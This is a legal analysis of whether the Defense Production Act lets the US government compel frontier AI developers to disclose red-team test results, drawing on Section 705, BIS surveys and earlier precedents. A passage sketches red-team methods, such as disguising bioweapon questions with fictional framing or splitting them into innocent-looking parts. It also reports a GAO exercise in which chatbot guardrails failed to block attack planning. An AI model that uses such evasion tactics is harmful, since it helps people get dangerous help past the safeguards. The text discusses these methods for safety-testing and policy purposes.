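# Can the Defense Production Act Compel AI Developers to Hand Over Red-Team Results?

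## The Defense Production Act, AI red-teaming and the question in dispute

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States statute that lets the President direct and support private industry for national defense. Administrations of both parties have used it to make manufacturers fill weapons contracts ahead of other orders, to finance the production of scarce materials, and to buy medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Biden put it to a new use on October 30, 2023, when Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 executive order) invoked the act to require companies building the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before anyone had established whether the act allowed such a requirement. The statute stayed in use, and a later administration could invoke it again to seek the same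 information.

### What the act does

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, trace it to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave the executive branch broad control of industry during World War II. Much of that control lapsed after 1945, and when war broke out in Korea, President Truman asked Congress for new powers, arguing that military and economic preparedness were inseparable. The resulting act had seven titles, which allowed the President to requisition property, fix wages and prices, ration consumer goods and force the settlement of some labor disputes. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, leaving Titles I, III and VII in force today.

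Title I lets the President require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work. Such a contract is called a rated order. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, cites the $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators that the Department of Health and Human Services placed with General Motors in April 2020. Most rated orders are far more routine, since the Department of Defense attaches a priority rating to virtually every contract that qualifies. Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities among users, but Presidents have seldom used this power since the Korean War.

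Title III lets the President finance production through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies or commitments to buy what a plant will make. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries.

Title VII contains the act's general provisions. It defines key terms, including "national defense," and sets the date on which most of the act's powers end unless Congress extends them, as it has done more than fifty times. Section 705, also in this title, gives the government the power to obtain information from private parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, uses this power to send out industry surveys, mandatory questionnaires about an industry's capacity to support national defense. The 2023 order rested on the same power.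 A demand under Section 705 requires a company to hand over information, but not to sell or build anything.

Every major power in the act depends on a connection to national defense, a term Congress has widened. In 1950 it meant the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. It now also covers energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Agencies have issued rated orders for hurricane repairs, and the Biden administration invoked Title I over a shortage of infant formula in 2022. Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, that President Trump had later formally found that shortfalls in energy production endanger national defense. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute,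 objects that the act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". This is a serious objection to the policy but a weaker legal one, because Congress itself wrote the wider definition. The harder legal question is whether even that definition covers a commercial AI model.

### What a red-team test is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that the 2023 order would affect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is another frontier developer. Few such developers exist because training these models takes vast computing power. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. The 2023 order's term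 for these models is "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable AI model that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety.

Developers test these models before release, and often afterwards. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A red-team test is an evaluation in which the testers act as adversaries and try to make the model fail or do harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. The 2023 order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Federal Register, 2023).

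Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. It might bring in biologists to ask the model the questions such a person would need answered, from how to obtain an organism to what to do when a step goes wrong. If the model refuses a plain question, they disguise it, for example by giving it a fictional setting or breaking it into innocent-looking parts. They may also run the same questions on a version of the model without safeguards, to see what it can produce without them. Specialists then grade the answers for accuracy and compare them with what the same novice could have found in a library or with a search engine. The comparison helps show how much danger the model adds, which is little if it only repeats a textbook but may be a lot if it can diagnose a beginner's mistakes.

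The red-team report records what the testers tried, which attempts worked, how good the dangerous answers were, and what the company then changed. The 2023 order required a developer to report the results and to describe the measures it had taken to improve its model's performance on the tests.

BIS gave two main reasons for wanting such documents. First, people may die if a defense manufacturer builds an AI model into military equipment and the model behaves unpredictably, so officials need to know how thoroughly the developer tested it. Second, hostile states or terrorists might use the same models to develop weapons against the military or the public, and the developer's own tests may be the earliest warning of which models would help them.

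The government can learn some of this by testing public products itself, without invoking the DPA. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026), published in November 2026, describes an exercise by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed attack plans, and the safety guardrails on all four failed to stop them. The exercise shows why officials might distrust a developer's assurance that its safeguards work. But outsiders can test a public product only after its release and with its safeguards in place, while the developer's records start earlier and are more detailed.

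Companies have good reason to guard that file. Anyone trying to defeat a model's safeguards could reuse the prompts that defeated them before. A rival could learn how the company trains and protects its models, and a plaintiff's lawyer could learn what the company knew about a danger before it released the product. BIS conceded in its proposed rule that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Section 705 forbids officials to publish confidential submissions unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defense, but that prohibition does not protect the file from hackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a later program could attract malicious actors by concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems.

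### The dispute so far

The 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start collecting information, and BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024. Boak (2024) reported the requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. That September, BIS proposed a rule to replace the single survey with quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Republicans called the use of the DPA "overreach", and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. According to CIO Dive, he called the reporting requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation. No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 705 covers AI test results. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, a legal analysis of how the act applies to AI, cites no such ruling.

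Officials remained interested in the act after the Biden order was revoked. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, a much more coercive power than the one Biden had used. Rozenshtein, writing in response to the threat, observes that the Biden order makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not reach AI at all, though it does not follow that every demand under the act is lawful. The point is fair, but an executive order shows only what one President believed the statute allowed, and a court would still have to interpret the statute itself.

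An executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days with a new model before its wider release, but participation is voluntary for now. By October the administration had still not published the framework for these reviews, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer may decline to take part. If one did, and officials still wanted its red-team results, Section 705 would be among the first legal authorities their lawyers considered.

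### The government's argument, step by step

Four questions determine how far the government can use the Defense Production Act to obtain red-team results. Does the act's power to obtain information cover tests that a private company ran for its own purposes? Is a general-purpose AI model, sold mostly to civilians, related closely enough to "national defense"? Did Congress authorize this use of the act clearly enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that powers of vast economic or political significance need clear authorization from Congress? If the government can demand the results of existing tests, can it also make a company run new ones?

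BIS gave a detailed official defense of the power in the introduction to its proposed reporting rule. Its reasoning comes down to these premises, the last of which BIS left unstated:

1. The DPA authorizes the President to make sure that US industry can supply the products and services that national defense requires.
2. Section 705 entitles the President to obtain from any person the information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, including information for studies of the industrial base. The President has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has passed it to BIS.
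3. Dual-use foundation models matter to the defense industrial base. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and they will need these more capable models to keep up with foreign competitors.
4. Officials cannot judge whether the models are safe and reliable enough for defense work, or prepare for their use by an enemy, unless they see the developers' test results, including red-team results.
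5. Officials need this information to be current. Regular reporting is therefore an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", and so a study of the kind that Section 705 permits.
6. The general words of the statute are clear enough to authorize all this, although Congress has never mentioned AI test results in the act.

If all six hold, BIS may require frontier developers to report their red-team results every quarter.

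The opening premises closely follow the statute's wording, so a company would probably gain little by attacking them. The connection between AI and defense production is more open to dispute, because BIS relied partly on what the models "could" do for military equipment once manufacturers had built them in. A company could also dispute the claim that quarterly reporting is merely a study, because a standing duty to report safety results, backed by penalties, starts to look more like supervision than a survey of the industry at a given moment.

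The fourth premise runs together the two reasons BIS gave for wanting the documents. A contractor who wants to put a model in an aircraft has a clear interest in whether it behaves reliably under strange inputs, but learns very little from a test of whether it can coach a novice in making a pathogen. BIS tied the biological test to the act on a different ground, that the results would help officials decide whether the defense industrial base needed new investment to counteract the danger. That may be true, but many hazards in commercial products call for some industrial response, and if this link is enough, Section 705 is very broad. If a court found the link too weak, the government might keep its access to reliability tests and lose the biological ones, which the 2023 order had singled out by name.

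The six premises also do not cover new tests. Until federal standards for red-teaming were ready, the 2023 order called for the results of certain tests "that the company has conducted". To compel a new test, the government would need a further premise, that the power to require reports includes the power to require the testing to be reported. If the government can collect only existing results, a developer that never tests its model for biological risk has nothing to hand over, and most of the burden falls on the most careful developers.

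## What Section 705 allows the government to demand

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) grew out of a wartime power. Neenan and Nicastro record that the Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the President obtain the information, records and reports he needed to enforce that act. The DPA included a similar power, which outlived the price and wage controls it had helped to enforce and whose wording would still suit an inspection of a factory's books.

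### Who must answer, and with what

The opening sentence of Section 705, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, entitles the President to demand information from "any person". In the government's compiled text of the act, that term covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and other organized groups, as well as state and local governments. The act separately defines a narrower term, "defense contractor", but Congress did not use it here. A developer that has never sold anything to the Pentagon is therefore a "person" under Section 705. So are others who may hold parts of a red-team file, such as the biologists who graded the answers or the cloud company whose computers ran the tests.

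The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also takes a wide view of whom it can survey. In its 2015 final rule on survey procedures, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, BIS explained that it chooses recipients by how likely they are to have relevant information. Their connection to the product can be remote, such as that of a raw materials supplier several transactions away from the finished product.

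The President may make the demand "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation binds everyone who fits its description, while a subpoena goes to a named person. "Otherwise" allows less formal methods, including a questionnaire with a covering letter. BIS first surveyed AI developers and then proposed a regulation.

The government may obtain information, require a person to provide reports and keep records, and take sworn testimony. It may also inspect books, records and other writings, as well as "premises or property".

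Section 705 covers both information and reports, which differ mainly in how much work the company must do. A developer can simply send a red-team report it has already written, but it would have to write a new document if officials required a quarterly summary in a government format. The government can therefore use Section 705 to demand new documents as well as existing ones, though the text does not directly settle whether it can also make a company run a test.

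A record-keeping order can take effect before officials ask to see anything. For example, if a developer normally deletes its red-team transcripts once a model is on sale, an order could require it to keep them.

The inspection power extends beyond documents to a developer's property, which includes the computers that store a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Officials could plausibly ask to see those computers, but they would learn almost nothing about biological risk by looking at them. They would want to run the model, which the word "inspection" does not obviously cover.

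If a written report is vague, officials could put the head of a red team under oath and ask which results the company left out. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. Congress added these rights in 1952. The section also gave immunity from prosecution to individuals who had to testify after claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, until Congress removed that protection in 1970.

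Subsection (b) lets a company keep its original records where it normally keeps them if it sends a copy certified under oath or agrees with the government on a statement of what the records contain. The second option might suit a developer that does not want its most effective attack prompts on a government computer, since the statement could leave out their exact wording. But officials who wanted the prompts themselves could refuse the statement and insist on a copy.

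### The purpose limit and the 2003 sentence on industry studies

All these demands must be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the DPA and the regulations and orders under it. "Necessary" alone might require officials to show that they could not do their work without the information. "Appropriate" is a much lower standard, perhaps requiring only a sensible connection to that work, and the reference to the President's discretion gives judges a reason to defer to him.

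The President has discretion over how much information is needed to administer the act, but it is less clear that this discretion extends to what counts as administering it. Section 705 contains no general power to investigate AI companies, so officials must connect each demand to a task under the DPA. If the Commerce Department were considering priority orders for computer chips, it could easily justify asking who holds the existing stock. For red-team results, BIS named an industry study as the task.

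Under the second sentence of Section 705(a), the President's authority "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies", provided that the studies assess the capabilities of the US industrial base to support national defense. Congress added this sentence in 2003 at the Commerce Department's request. Karan Bhatia, a senior Commerce official, argued for it at a June 2003 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs' *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act* (2003). He called the amendment "minor" but important. He said the department already relied on Section 705 for its industry studies and was confident that Congress had intended this, but wanted the statute to be explicit. In the proposed version of its survey rule, BIS traced the practice of requiring survey responses back to the mid-1980s.

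The House Committee on Financial Services had approved the same wording that spring. Its *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (2003) noted that an executive order directed the Commerce Department to conduct industry analyses under the DPA, but Section 705 did not specifically mention them. The committee called this change and two others "minor technical amendments". Congress enacted the sentence that December in Public Law 108-195, under the heading "Clarification of Presidential Authority".

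The amendment therefore confirmed an existing practice. Before 2003, a company could have argued that a general study of its industry was not part of "administering" the DPA, but the amendment rules that argument out. In a dispute over AI, the government can rely on the word "includes", which makes studies one example of the power, not its limit. A developer can reply that Bhatia and the House committee were discussing studies the department was already doing, and that neither suggested the sentence would support a program of safety reporting. The legislative history helps the developer more on the question of scale, though a judge who found the text clear might give that history little weight.

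Even a genuine study must concern the capabilities of the industrial base. The act defines the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources that supply materials or services for national defense, or could reasonably be expected to. A developer without a defense contract might fit the second part if the military were likely to want its models. The act does not define "capabilities". The word could cover only how much an industry can produce and how quickly, or it could include whether the product is safe and reliable, as BIS believes. The act's statement of policy urges defense procurement agencies to "continuously assess" the industrial base. This supports BIS's argument that it needs current information, but the passage goes on to list production sources, materials and skilled workers, not product safety.

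### Conditions the government must meet first

Section 705 requires the President to issue regulations that put two conditions on the power. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Officials must also confirm that no "adequate and authoritative data" are available from a federal or other responsible agency.

BIS put these conditions in section 702.2 of its survey rules, and its own staff decide whether a survey meets them. The first condition therefore does little to restrict BIS, but it still helps companies somewhat, because BIS must commit to a purpose. If BIS said a survey was meant to assess how reliably AI models would work in military equipment, a developer could fairly object to a question about its chatbot's political opinions.

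The second condition could matter more for AI, because other agencies may already have test results. A developer that had shared its results under the voluntary program of June 2026 might argue that BIS should get them from the agency that received them. The statutory test is whether data are available from another agency, while the test in BIS's rule is whether they are available "to BIS". BIS explained in 2015 that it may use a survey to request the same information that another agency holds, if BIS cannot obtain it from that agency. That reading is reasonable where the other agency has promised secrecy or has no legal power to share, but much weaker where BIS has not asked that agency for the data.

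The Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to limit the burden of federal forms, also restricts BIS surveys. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the surveys under that law before BIS sends them out. If a survey is subject to the law and does not display a valid control number from that office, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it.

### How the power passes from the President to BIS

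BIS holds the President's Section 705 power mainly through Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed on March 16, 2012. Section 104 of the order requires the Secretary of Commerce to analyze the industrial base's ability to support national defense. Section 802 gives agency heads the President's Title VII powers, with some exceptions, for the work assigned to them, and allows them to delegate those powers. President Trump has kept the order in use. His second-term executive order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, amends a provision on energy supplies rather than replacing the 2012 delegation.

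The delegation has a gap that a company's lawyers might notice. Section 802 of the order ties the subpoena power to the parts on rated orders, allocations and financing, to a report on arms sales, and to the Treasury's reviews of foreign investment. The subpoena clause does not mention the part of the order that contains the instruction to study industries. BIS's rules nonetheless provide for a subpoena when a company fails to answer a survey.

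BIS has a reasonable answer to this objection. The order delegates Title VII authority in general terms, then introduces these powers with the word "include." But if the general delegation already covered every subpoena, it is hard to see why the order singles some out. The objection might delay a subpoena, but it would not protect a developer for long, because the President could amend the order and the duty to answer a survey does not depend on a subpoena.

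### The survey regulations

BIS's rules for surveys are in Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS adopted them in 2015 without substantive changes after receiving only two comments, one suggesting that the DPA might be outdated and another mostly about insurance law. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the regulations, still showed the same six sections and a supplement, with no section on AI reporting.

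The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces the rules in full on its *Industrial Base Surveys* page. A recipient must answer completely and on time, and BIS will treat a response as inadequate if it gives totals where the survey asked for specifics. For example, if BIS asked for the result of each test, a developer could not report only that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests. The duty to answer also overrides private non-disclosure agreements, so a developer could not refuse because it had promised confidentiality to an outside red-team company.

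BIS may exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the technology under study, or has been in business for less than a year. The last exemption might matter for AI, since a well-funded start-up could train a powerful model in its first year. But BIS does not have to grant an exemption, and requesting one does not pause the deadline to respond. BIS generally extends deadlines by no more than two weeks.

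The rules define a survey as a request for information to help assess an industry or technology and develop a "corresponding study". Surveys typically cover topics such as suppliers, finances, employment, research and equipment, but BIS reserves the right to ask about others. In the 2015 proposal, BIS also described surveys as "one-time exercises", unlike the quarterly AI reports it proposed nine years later.

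### What happens if a company refuses

If a company does not answer a survey, the government usually issues a subpoena next. If the company disobeys the subpoena, the government can apply to a federal district court wherever the company resides or does business. The court may order the company to produce documents, give testimony or both, and can punish disobedience as contempt.

This clause does not mention inspections. If a developer refused to admit an inspector, the government would probably use Section 706, which lets it ask a court to enforce any provision of the act.

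Under subsection (c), it is also a crime to willfully fail to do what Section 705 or its regulations require, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992. The word "willfully" should protect a company that misunderstood a question or missed a deadline by accident, but probably not one that read the demand and decided to ignore it. A $10,000 fine would matter little to a company that trains frontier models, but the possibility of prison would worry its executives more. Section 705 also does not limit the penalties a court may impose for contempt.

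### Confidentiality

Section 705(d) protects information if the President considers it confidential or the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment. BIS goes further and treats every survey response as confidential. An official who willfully publishes or discloses protected information faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to provide it.

The national-defense exception applies when secrecy would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". For BIS surveys, the bureau's head, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, makes that decision. An Under Secretary might use the exception to warn other developers about an attack that defeats everyone's safeguards. The text does not require notifying the company first.

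It is less clear whether BIS may pass a red-team report to another agency. The section forbids officials to publish or disclose protected information, but does not say whether this covers disclosure within the government. In 1953 Congress added a special rule for information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which had run the Korean War price controls. That rule barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed it in 1992. Since Congress knew how to forbid sharing between agencies and did not do so in the general rule, the government has a fair argument that BIS may share the report. A developer could answer that the word "disclosed" would add little to "published" if it did not cover private transfers. A company with sensitive results has good reason to ask BIS who else will see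 them.

### Protection from lawsuits and the procedure for new rules

Section 707 shields people from liability for damages or penalties for any act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the DPA, even if a court later finds it invalid. Its best-known use is protecting suppliers who delay a commercial customer's order to fill a military one. In 2003, the Defense Department asked Congress to make the protection permanent, citing airlines that had carried troops around the time of the Gulf War, when the DPA had temporarily expired. Congress agreed, so Section 707 is no longer subject to the act's sunset.

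An AI developer might need Section 707's protection if it gave BIS an outside tester's report that it had promised to keep secret. Part 702 requires companies to answer surveys, so a developer that handed over the report in response to one would have a strong claim to immunity from a suit for breach of contract. Section 707 would be much less help if the report showed that the company had released a model it knew to be dangerous, because an injured user would be suing over the release, which did not result from answering the survey. The section also does not clearly protect a company that volunteers its results, so a developer willing to share them might prefer to receive a formal demand.

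Section 709 exempts DPA regulations from the main rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules, but restores much of the usual procedure. The government must publish a proposed regulation, allow at least 30 days for public comment, consider every comment and respond in writing. It may skip these steps for a temporary regulation in urgent and compelling circumstances, but it must still take comments before making any regulation final. The full process applies to a permanent reporting rule but not to individual questionnaires, so Section 709 did not require BIS to invite comments before it sent the January 2024 survey.

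### Sample demands and the clauses behind them

The table matches demands that officials might make of an AI developer with the words of Section 705 they would most naturally rely on. In several cases, it is disputed whether those words are enough to authorize the demand.

| Demand on the developer | Clause it would rest on |
|---|---|
| Hand over an existing red-team report | "obtain such information" |
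| Answer a one-time survey on chips, staff and suppliers | "obtain information in order to perform industry studies" |
| Report safety test results every quarter | "require such reports" |
| Keep transcripts of all red-team tests for three years | "the keeping of such records" |
| Let officials read test logs at the company's offices | "inspection of the books, records, and other writings" |
| Let officials examine the computers that store the model | inspection of "premises or property" |
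| Let officials run their own tests on the model | inspection of "property", or "obtain such information" |
| Send the head of the red team to answer questions under oath | "take the sworn testimony" |
| Run a new biological test and report the results | "require such reports" |
| Delay a model's release until officials have read the results | No clause of Section 705 mentions this |

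## How the Commerce Department has used and enforced its industry surveys

The Commerce Department has used Section 705 mainly to learn what American industry can produce and where its supplies come from. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for survey recipients, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys since 1986. Topics have ranged from NASA's rocket suppliers to health care products. Two episodes come closer to a demand for AI test results. In 2011, BIS asked telecommunications companies about security problems in their networks, and in 2021, the Commerce Secretary threatened to use the DPA against chip companies that withheld data.

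### From request to report

A survey usually begins with a request from another agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists the Department of Defense, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA among the requesters. BIS explained that many agencies can no longer afford such studies and lack both the analysts and the legal authority to make companies answer, so they rely on BIS for its staff and its Section 705 power. Its Defense Industrial Base Division now does this work, which the Office of Technology Evaluation did in 2011.

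Analysts draft a questionnaire, test it on government and university experts and on companies in the industry, and revise it based on their comments. Some companies can therefore object to a badly framed question before answering it becomes compulsory. BIS used to seek OMB's approval separately for each survey, which could take a long time. It now has a generic clearance, a standing approval for a family of similar surveys. OMB still reviews each questionnaire, but the public can comment only when BIS renews the clearance. The 2025 renewal notice drew one comment, which BIS dismissed as unrelated to the surveys.

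This shortcut makes sense when the surveys are similar. BIS told OMB that most of them cover the same standard business topics, and that some add "a few non-standard questions". But BIS listed its 2024 survey of AI developers under the same clearance, so it can send companies a questionnaire on a new subject without a separate round of public comment.

BIS then sends each company a letter and directions to a spreadsheet. The form usually asks for three years of past data and an estimate for one year ahead, and BIS expects it to take 8 to 14 hours. Small firms may be able to give financial totals instead of the full balance sheets that larger firms must provide. BIS typically finishes its report 12 to 18 months after the original request. It publishes the data only in aggregate, and respondents can ask for a copy of the public version.

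Red-team results would fit this routine badly. A developer might have replaced the model before the report came out. Aggregation would also protect confidentiality less, because there are so few frontier developers that an informed reader might guess which one had the worst result.

The program is also smaller than its paperwork suggests. BIS estimated in the 2025 filing that it would survey about 28,000 companies a year and that they would spend 308,000 hours responding. The estimate looks more like an upper limit than a forecast, because BIS also said that it runs at most three assessments at once. It budgeted for four employees and a total cost to the government of $576,876 a year. A staff that size can process many spreadsheets of sales figures, but it would probably need outside specialists to judge whether a model's answers could help someone make a pathogen.

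### Capacity, supply chains and finances

The *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive'* is a good example of a routine survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began it in June 2012 with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. The agencies wanted to understand the network of companies that develop, build and maintain space products, because officials knew little about the problems of suppliers lower down the chain. The study covered commercial space companies as well as military and intelligence suppliers.

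BIS has gone further into civilian industry since then. In 2024 it surveyed the use of mature-node chips, the older generations of semiconductor that still run many cars, appliances and weapons. Officials feared that Chinese factories would flood the market with these chips and make it impossible to secure a domestic supply. BIS required responses from major companies that make, assemble or distribute products containing microelectronics in sectors that support national security and critical infrastructure, and from companies that designed or supplied mature-node chips made in China. A company could fall into either group without having a defense contract, which helps the government's case against an AI developer that sells mostly to civilians.

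The instructions for the chip survey also show how much work BIS normally expects. Companies could give estimates, and BIS told them not to ask their suppliers for data they lacked, because it wanted "the data and knowledge available within your organization". BIS said it would collect the information once, though it might carry out similar studies later. A demand for an existing red-team report would fit this approach, but a demand for information the company does not already have would not.

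Congress itself ordered one of these studies, the *Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Section 9904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required the Commerce Secretary to assess the chip industry and to include a mandatory survey under Section 705. The government could cite this as evidence that Congress knows about and approves of compulsory surveys of commercial industries. A developer could reply that Congress gave a specific instruction for chips and has given none for AI safety tests. That argument has some merit, but BIS had already carried out dozens of assessments without a specific instruction from Congress.

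Commerce still uses this power regularly. On November 16, 2026, BIS and the Pentagon began notifying about 500 companies and other organizations of a survey on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), the military wants to know why it takes so long and costs so much to qualify printed parts as fit for use. Qualification can take years because it must cover the raw powder, printer calibration, software and finished shape. The survey asks about capital spending, how heavily companies use their machines, where they get materials and how they integrate software. Officials plan to use the answers to set common qualification standards across the armed services and decide where to invest.

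This survey has more to do with testing than most, but its subject is the cost and delay of testing, and the announced topics do not include test results for particular parts. The announcement does show that BIS studies can lead to standards, in this case for products the military buys.

BIS therefore has a strong legal basis for asking about capacity, supply chains and finances. It has done so for four decades, and Congress confirmed the practice in 2003 and relied on it again for chips. A developer that refused to say how many chips it owned or who supplied them would have a weak case.

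### The 2011 telecommunications survey

The best precedent for demanding information about security is the *National Security Assessment* of US information networks by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It began at the Defense Department, whose networks office worried that a global market in communications equipment had created risks for the department's information and weapons systems. In its justification to OMB, BIS said it planned to survey about 900 companies with land networks, undersea cables or satellite ground stations, and that the one-time request would take each company about 14 hours.

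In a form letter, Botwin (2011), the head of BIS's industrial studies, told companies that federal law required them to answer within 30 days. The letter's stated aims were mild, such as learning how often companies replaced their equipment and understanding "issues affecting network reliability and integrity". The Washington Examiner's *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware*, which carried a Bloomberg story, however, described the survey as part of a hunt for Chinese spying. Bloomberg, which had seen a copy, reported that the survey required a detailed account of foreign-made hardware and software.

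The draft questionnaire that BIS filed for OMB's approval for the *National Security Assessment* ran to more than 50 pages. Companies had to list the brands of equipment at each facility, rank how often anyone updated it remotely from outside the United States, and describe how they kept software updates secure. In a section on counterfeits, they had to say whether they checked incoming equipment for fake parts and reported suspicious ones to federal authorities.

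The questions closest to red-teaming came near the end. BIS asked which types of equipment the company tested for signs of compromise. It asked how many times the company had detected unauthorized electronic hardware connected to the facility in each year from 2007 to 2010. It also asked how often staff had found undocumented functions in hardware or software that would let someone copy, alter or redirect data. Companies usually discover a hidden function in a router only by looking for one, so BIS was asking for the findings of security checks.

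An AI developer could still distinguish this survey from a demand for its red-team file. Most of the equipment came from other manufacturers, so network operators that reported hidden functions were largely reporting other companies' faults, while a developer would be reporting flaws in its own product. The security section also consisted mostly of yearly counts and check boxes. An operator could report three hidden functions in a year without explaining how any of them worked, whereas a red-team report may contain the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

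The draft survey also did not require companies to look for security problems. A company that never scanned for malware could tick "Never", and one that kept no records of odd network behavior could say so. The government can therefore cite the survey to support collecting existing security findings, but the survey offers little support for compelling new tests.

Employees of AT&T and Qwest had advised BIS on the draft survey, but two trade associations, CTIA and the U.S. Telecom Association, protested to Commerce Secretary Gary Locke on June 8, 2011. According to Fierce Network, a trade news site, they complained that they did not know how the government would use and share the data, and that its reliance on the DPA made this worse. CTIA argued that carriers had traditionally given the government information voluntarily. As reported, the associations objected to compulsion and secrecy but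 did not argue that Section 705 does not cover security incidents.

Companies also doubted that BIS could keep their answers safe. *Obama invokes Cold War-era national security powers to unmask Chinese telecom spyware* (2011), a fuller copy of the Bloomberg story on the Nunez Report blog, cites an unnamed former official who said that in 2006 Chinese hackers had broken into the Commerce unit running the survey, and that the department refused a request for specific protocols to protect the data. A single anonymous account is weak evidence, but an AI developer would have the same worry about a file of working attacks on its model.

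According to BIS's public summary of the *National Security Assessment*, 89 network operators supplied information. This does not mean that some 800 companies refused, because the figure of 900 was a plan, and James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert whom Bloomberg interviewed, said the survey went to dozens of companies. BIS had planned to publish a final report in August 2011 but instead restricted it to authorized staff at the Defense Department and other designated agencies. This suggests that BIS can keep a sensitive study from the public and expects to share its findings widely within the government.

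The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has carried out at least one other study with a security theme. Its *U.S. Biomedical Industry Cyber Survey*, which BIS called limited, asked what the industry regarded as its critical information and how companies protected it from hackers. Asking how a company protects its secrets is different from asking whether its own product is dangerous.

### The 2021 semiconductor request

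Ten years after the telecommunications survey, the department obtained sensitive data without formally using Section 705. A chip shortage had idled US car plants, and Commerce officials had tried for months to find out how manufacturers were dividing the supply. Many companies refused to hand over business data, the Los Angeles Times (2021) reported. In September 2021 the department issued a public questionnaire and gave companies 45 days to answer.

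The department asked for information that companies would normally keep from their competitors. In the Federal Register's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), it asked chip companies to name the three largest customers for each product and estimate each customer's share of sales. It also asked for the past month's sales, the places where the company made and packaged its chips, and how long customers had to wait compared with 2019.

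Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told industry representatives that she might invoke the DPA or other tools if they withheld information. According to the Taipei Times (2021), she said she did not want to make anything compulsory, but if companies did not comply, "then they'll leave me no choice". Raimondo phoned the heads of the major chip producers in the last two weeks before the deadline. On the day of the deadline, she told Bloomberg that all of them had promised to comply. She had not yet seen the data but was optimistic that she would not need the act. The U.S. Department of Commerce later counted more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer.

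The threat probably helped, since many companies had refused similar requests before, but nobody can separate its effect from that of a personal call from a cabinet secretary. The threat was also credible. BIS surveys routinely cover customers, sales and delivery times, so a company that held out could expect to receive a compulsory survey and to lose if it challenged the questions.

A similar threat to an AI developer would have a weaker legal basis, but it might still work. A developer that wanted government contracts, or wanted to avoid a public fight over safety, might hand over its red-team results before officials made a formal demand. The government would then have the documents, but whether Section 705 covers them would remain unsettled. For the same reason, the 2021 episode is better evidence of the government's bargaining power than of its legal authority.

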